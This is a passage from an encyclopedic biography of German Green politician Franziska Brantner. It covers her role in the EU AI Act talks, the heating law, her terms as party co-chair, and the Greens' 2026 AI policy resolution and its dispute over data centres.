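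Brantner was pleased with the result. She said the government had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law entirely, and that for models without systemic risk the negotiators had adopted "exactly the proposal" it had made. Brandl thought the deal left out most of the joint paper, and his colleague Thomas Jarzombek called the outcome the "worst of both worlds", with too much bureaucracy for models and too much room for facial recognition.

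Brantner had a point about the initiative's influence, as Meyer-Cabri also said that it had left models less tightly regulated than Parliament had first planned. But the Act was not "exactly the proposal". The November paper proposed a code instead of a legal duty, while under the Act a developer that ignores the code still has the duty and can be fined. Brantner herself welcomed the new transparency rules because small companies with high-risk products needed information from developers, the same argument critics had made in November.

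The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to a Justice Ministry statement quoted by ZEVEDI (2024), a German research centre on digitalisation. Brantner continued to defend it against business complaints. In an ntv interview reproduced in Aussiedlerbote's *"Germany-made" could be a trusted mark for artificial intelligence*, she conceded that a risk-based law was complicated. She argued that common standards would give Europe one large market, and that German engineering firms could do well in it by combining AI with their production data.

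The duties for general-purpose models, which Germany had wanted to leave to codes without penalties, have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The heating law

Wenzel and, among the civil servants, Patrick Graichen were responsible for heating, the subject of the ministry's most disputed law. Brantner worked in other fields, but she was part of Habeck's team and, as party leader, later had to answer for its record.

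The law, an amendment to the Buildings Energy Act, requires new heating systems to run on at least 65% renewable energy. For many owners this means a heat pump or a connection to district heating. Habeck's ministry originally wanted the rule to cover almost every new system from January 2024. Owners could keep a working gas or oil boiler and repair it if it broke down.

The newspaper *Bild* obtained a draft in February 2023, before the coalition had settled how much financial help owners would receive. Many people therefore heard about the obligation well before they heard about the subsidies. They worried about the cost, whether heat pumps would suit older houses and how to find someone to install them. The Free Democrats fought the bill even after their own ministers had approved it in cabinet. In July the Constitutional Court stopped the Bundestag from voting before the summer break because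 members had not had enough time to study the changes.

The Bundestag passed a softer version on 8 September 2023. From 2024 the 65% rule applied only to new buildings in new development areas. For other buildings it would take effect only after local heating plans, which large cities had to finish by mid-2026 and smaller places by mid-2028. Subsidies covered up to 70% of the cost.

Brantner spoke about her time in the ministry at the party congress that re-elected her on 5 December 2026. dpa-AFX's *Brantner mit über 80 Prozent als Grünen-Chefin wiedergewählt* (2026) reported that she admitted mistakes had been made, for example in winning people over to climate-friendlier heating. The confusion over subsidies supports her point, but better persuasion alone would probably not have saved the first draft. The coalition also had to change the deadlines, because many owners could not judge their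 options until they knew whether their street would get district heating.

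## Co-chair of the Greens since November 2024

Brantner became co-chair after Ricarda Lang and Omid Nouripour, who had led the Greens since early 2022, gave up the post early. On 25 September 2024 they announced that the whole federal board would step down. The party had done badly in four elections in under four months. In June its share of the German vote in the European election fell to 11.9%, from 20.5% in 2019. In September it missed the 5% needed for seats in Thuringia and Brandenburg, and only just stayed in the Saxon parliament. Nouripour said the Brandenburg result showed the party's deepest crisis in a decade.

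Brantner was a close ally of Habeck, who was preparing to lead the Greens into the next federal election. With her as co-chair, he could expect the party headquarters and his campaign to work together. But the party would find it harder to distance itself from his ministry, which many voters associated with the heating law.

At the congress in Wiesbaden on 16 November 2024, 78.15% of the delegates voted for Brantner, who faced an opponent for the post reserved for a woman, according to dpa-AFX. Banaszak, a Bundestag member from Duisburg and former chair of the party in North Rhine-Westphalia, received about 93%. A biography published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation incorrectly dates Brantner's election to 2023.

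Brantner remained parliamentary state secretary until 6 May 2025, so she held the party and ministry posts together for 171 days. During that time the ministry could do much less than before, because the Social Democrats and Greens were governing without a majority. Scholz had dismissed his Free Democrat finance minister, Christian Lindner, ten days before Brantner's election as co-chair.

### The 2025 election and opposition

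The day after electing Brantner, the delegates made Habeck their candidate for chancellor. She later wrote that her first task as co-chair had been to support him in the campaign. In the election of 23 February 2025 the Greens won 11.6%, down from just under 15% in 2021, and their group in the Bundestag shrank from 118 members to 85. Brantner lost the Heidelberg district to the Christian Democrats but stayed in parliament through the party's list in Baden-Württemberg.

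Brantner had been co-chair for only 99 days, so the election result is weak evidence about her leadership. The party's candidate, its record in government and its level of support at the start of the campaign were all in place before she took over.

In March 2025, before the Greens went into opposition, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wanted to change the constitution so that Germany could borrow more for defence and set up a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. They needed a two-thirds majority, which they could reach with the Greens in the outgoing Bundestag but not in the new one. The Greens first refused, then agreed after securing €100 billion of the fund for climate protection and modernising the economy. Brantner and Banaszak took part in the talks along with Katharina Dröge and Britta Haßelmann, who lead the parliamentary group.

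Friedrich Merz's government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats took office on 6 May. The two best-known Greens then left German politics. Habeck had said the day after the election that he would not seek a leading role, and he gave up his seat in early September. Annalena Baerbock, the former foreign minister, left the Bundestag in the summer and became president of the UN General Assembly.

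Their departure made Brantner and Banaszak more prominent but gave them no new powers. The co-chairs run the federal board, prepare its main motions for the party congress and speak for the party in public. Delegates can change or reject those motions. The parliamentary group has its own leaders and decides what to propose in the Bundestag.

### The case for a second term

Brantner announced on 27 September 2026 that she would stand again. Berlin and the eastern states of Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania had voted that month, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had made gains. In her candidacy letter, *Zukunft gestalten statt zusehen* (2026), Brantner told party members to question how they had dealt with the AfD. "Outrage alone has not made it smaller", she wrote. She wanted the Greens to concentrate on everyday problems, listen instead of lecturing, and be more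 present in places where anti-democratic forces are strong.

Brantner set out three aims:

- Climate protection should become a promise of prosperity that people notice in their electricity bills, in buses that actually run and in secure jobs.
- The state should work faster and more simply, so that people can carry out their own plans.
- The Greens should become more clearly the party of people who solve local problems, for example as volunteers, and should connect their work and learn from it.

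She also called for limits on large fortunes and for ways to help people with little money build savings. She wanted Germany to take more responsibility for Europe's security, but never on its own. This fits her long-standing preference for common European institutions.

The letter is clearer about how the party should behave than about what policies it should enact. Brantner did not say how she would limit large fortunes or which rules she would drop to make the state work faster. Her self-criticism was also mostly collective, and she named no decision of her own that she would now make differently. At the December congress, however, she was more specific about the ministry's mistakes over heating.

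She was more concrete on the Middle East, which she counted among the "painful and disputed" parts of the party's work since the election. The position she described opposes all antisemitism and supports Israel's right to exist, while clearly opposing the Israeli government's policy in Gaza, settlement building and settler violence in the West Bank. These views are compatible, but party members may still disagree about which to put first in a particular vote or statement.

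Brantner assessed her first term favourably. She wrote that she had grown into the role, and pointed to new types of events, a reform of the party's structures and successful elections in Baden-Württemberg and Munich.

On 8 October, Brantner and Banaszak presented the main motions for the congress. Schulze (2026) reported in the Berlin newspaper taz, under the headline *Grünen-Spitze will mehr Willy Brandt wagen*, that they saw the political system in crisis after the AfD's successes. The headline alludes to the Social Democrat chancellor who promised in 1969 to "dare more democracy". The co-chairs' answers to the crisis included Green family festivals, less bureaucracy and taxes on the rich. The festivals follow from the letter's argument that the party has to meet people who would never come to a party meeting.

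#### How others judged her

Four days later, taz published *Sie kann alles. Außer strahlen?*, a profile of Brantner by Schulze (2026). He agreed with her that she had grown into the office and described her as meticulous, but he thought she reached people's hearts only when she spoke to them in person.

Schulze followed Brantner on a campaign tour of bars in Rostock. After midnight a young man shouted at her that his boss took all the money, and that the Greens were a bourgeois party and therefore complicit. Although she had to be in Stralsund the next morning to clean up the Baltic coast with volunteers, she stayed and asked him what exactly bothered him and his friends. She replied that she thought the system could be improved.

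The scene supports both halves of Schulze's judgment. Brantner listened to someone who disliked her party, as she would ask the party to do, and answered an angry man with a careful sentence. Such patience can win over individuals, but most voters see party leaders only on a screen.

The German news agency dpa focused on the attempt to change the party's manner. Herzog and Clasmann (2026), in *Grüne wollen bei Wachstum und KI nicht auf der Bremse stehen*, summed up the co-chairs' ambition with a cruder German phrase for "not getting on people's nerves", which was meant to make the Greens acceptable to more people. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Brantner und Banaszak bleiben Grünen-Chefs* (2026) likewise described appealing to outsiders as a goal both co-chairs shared, although they come from different wings of the party.

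### Re-election in December 2026

The party congress in Berlin re-elected both co-chairs on 5 December 2026.

| | November 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brantner | 78.15%, against an opponent | 80.26%, unopposed |
| Banaszak | about 93% | 81.77% |

Brantner's share rose by about two percentage points, but the two votes are hard to compare. In 2024, delegates who preferred someone else could vote for the other candidate. In 2026 she ran unopposed, and almost a fifth of the delegates still did not support her. Banaszak clearly lost support. He had been about 15 points ahead of Brantner in 2024, but the gap was less than two points in 2026, and the delegates seem to have judged them more as a pair.

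In her speech Brantner asked the party to go out to people, including "those who don't welcome us with a sunflower", the party's symbol.

The congress did not settle who will lead the next federal campaign. dpa-AFX noted that the question had been open since Habeck and Baerbock withdrew, and that the party must also decide whether it is confident enough to nominate a candidate for chancellor. The next regular election is due in early 2029. Brantner's new term ends in late 2028, so she would probably have to win another party vote just before the campaign simply to remain co-chair.

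### The Greens and AI in 2026

The Greens paid much more attention to AI in the second half of 2026. At the start of July, their parliamentary group demanded €100 billion of investment in European AI. According to *Grüne fordern 100 Milliarden Euro für KI-Investitionen* (2026), this was a response to the blocking of the most capable American models. The party was therefore concerned about access as well as safety, since companies and public offices that rely on foreign models have no good substitute if they lose them.

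In September the party announced a regular dialogue on AI with people from business, science and civil society. *Grüne starten regelmäßigen KI-Dialog* (2026) reported that the party wanted to approach the subject more strategically. The dialogue can inform the party's positions but does not decide them.

The Greens also called a Bundestag debate on the subject on 25 September. Members of several parliamentary groups wanted more safety and more independence in AI, according to *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). These aims can conflict because safety tests and legal duties cost money, and a European company trying to catch up can afford them less easily than a large American one. Brantner had faced the same conflict in 2023, when she defended codes of conduct for foundation models that initially carried no penalties.

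On 13 November the Bundestag held its first debate on a Green motion (21/8810) whose title calls for stronger AI safety and effective limits on the risks of powerful AI systems. According to Hausding (2026), in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the plan was to debate the motion for 30 minutes and then refer it to committee, so no final vote was due that day. The governing parties have enough votes to reject it. Even if it passed, it would not be a law and would only call on the government to act.

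Shortly before the congress, the Greens also proposed an AI tax on international technology companies. The money would go to education or help stabilise the social insurance system, according to *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026). German social insurance depends heavily on wage contributions, so it would lose income if AI replaced many workers.

#### The congress resolution

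The congress's last day, 6 December, dealt mainly with AI and digital policy. The draft resolution, KI-03, had been online since November for party members to amend. Schachenmayr's *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* proposed one set of changes and reproduced much of the draft.

The draft begins with the benefits and dangers of AI. The benefits include new medicines, better control of energy networks and relief from monotonous work. The dangers include large job losses, the spread of biological weapons and AI agents that break into company and government systems. In the worst case, according to the draft, an increasingly autonomous AI could wipe out humanity, though nobody can seriously predict how the technology will develop.

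In the draft, the Greens proposed that Europe build more of its own digital technology as well as regulate. They wrote that Europe had good reasons to regulate digital change but had invested "dramatically too little" in its own technology. They wanted the EU's next long-term budget to include at least €100 billion for AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it needs. The Commission has proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, so €100 billion would be about a twentieth of the total. A German opposition party can't secure this alone, because all member states must agree on the budget and the European Parliament must consent.

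The draft also called for the state to act as a reliable major customer for European AI companies. Public contracts would give them predictable income while they are still small. The risk is that public offices would have to use a weaker product than they could buy elsewhere.

The draft assigned responsibility to everyone who develops, offers or uses AI systems. This is, at least in principle, stricter towards developers than the position Brantner had defended for the government in 2023, though it leaves open what the law would require of them.

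The main dispute was about data centres. In *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, Marxen (2026) wanted to delete the statement that Europe needs more of them, while Schachenmayr wanted to limit their size and energy sources.

| Issue | Draft | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data centres | Europe needs more | Delete this; people's water and energy come first (Marxen) |
| Fossil power | None generated on the site of new centres | No new centres that rely on gas or other fossil energy at all (Schachenmayr) |
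| Size | Preference for sustainable centres when allocating grid connections | A maximum of 25 megawatts for each new centre (Schachenmayr) |
| Waste heat | No figure in the disputed passage | Centres must reuse 60%, not the 20% the law requires from 2028 (Schachenmayr) |

The size limit would have had the largest effect on the rest of the resolution. An advanced AI chip needs well over a kilowatt once cooling and other equipment are included, so 25 megawatts would supply perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 chips. Developers train the strongest models on far more. Europe could still have run many AI services from centres of that size, but would have struggled to train models that compete with American ones. The critics also had a point, because even a data centre that buys only green electricity uses power and grid capacity that homes and factories may need.

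Each amendment needed 91 co-sponsors, including 46 women, before its supporters could submit it. In November Marxen had 53 and Schachenmayr 18.

The congress backed expanding AI in Europe. Schulze (2026) reported in *Grüne wollen europäischen Ausbau von künstlicher Intelligenz* that the critics failed to get the ecological requirements they wanted. Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) reported that the party warned about the climate effects of data centres but wanted to shape AI in Europe rather than slow it down. Younger speakers tended to stress the risks, even though young people use AI more than older people.

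These texts came from the party and its parliamentary group, and it is hard to tell how much Brantner herself contributed. In her candidacy letter, she described "tech bros" as opponents of the Greens and said she wanted to defend a shared sense of reality against the power of the large platforms, but AI was not among her three aims. AI may take up more of her second term, since the draft resolution instructed the federal board, which she leads with Banaszak, to make it a priority for 2027.
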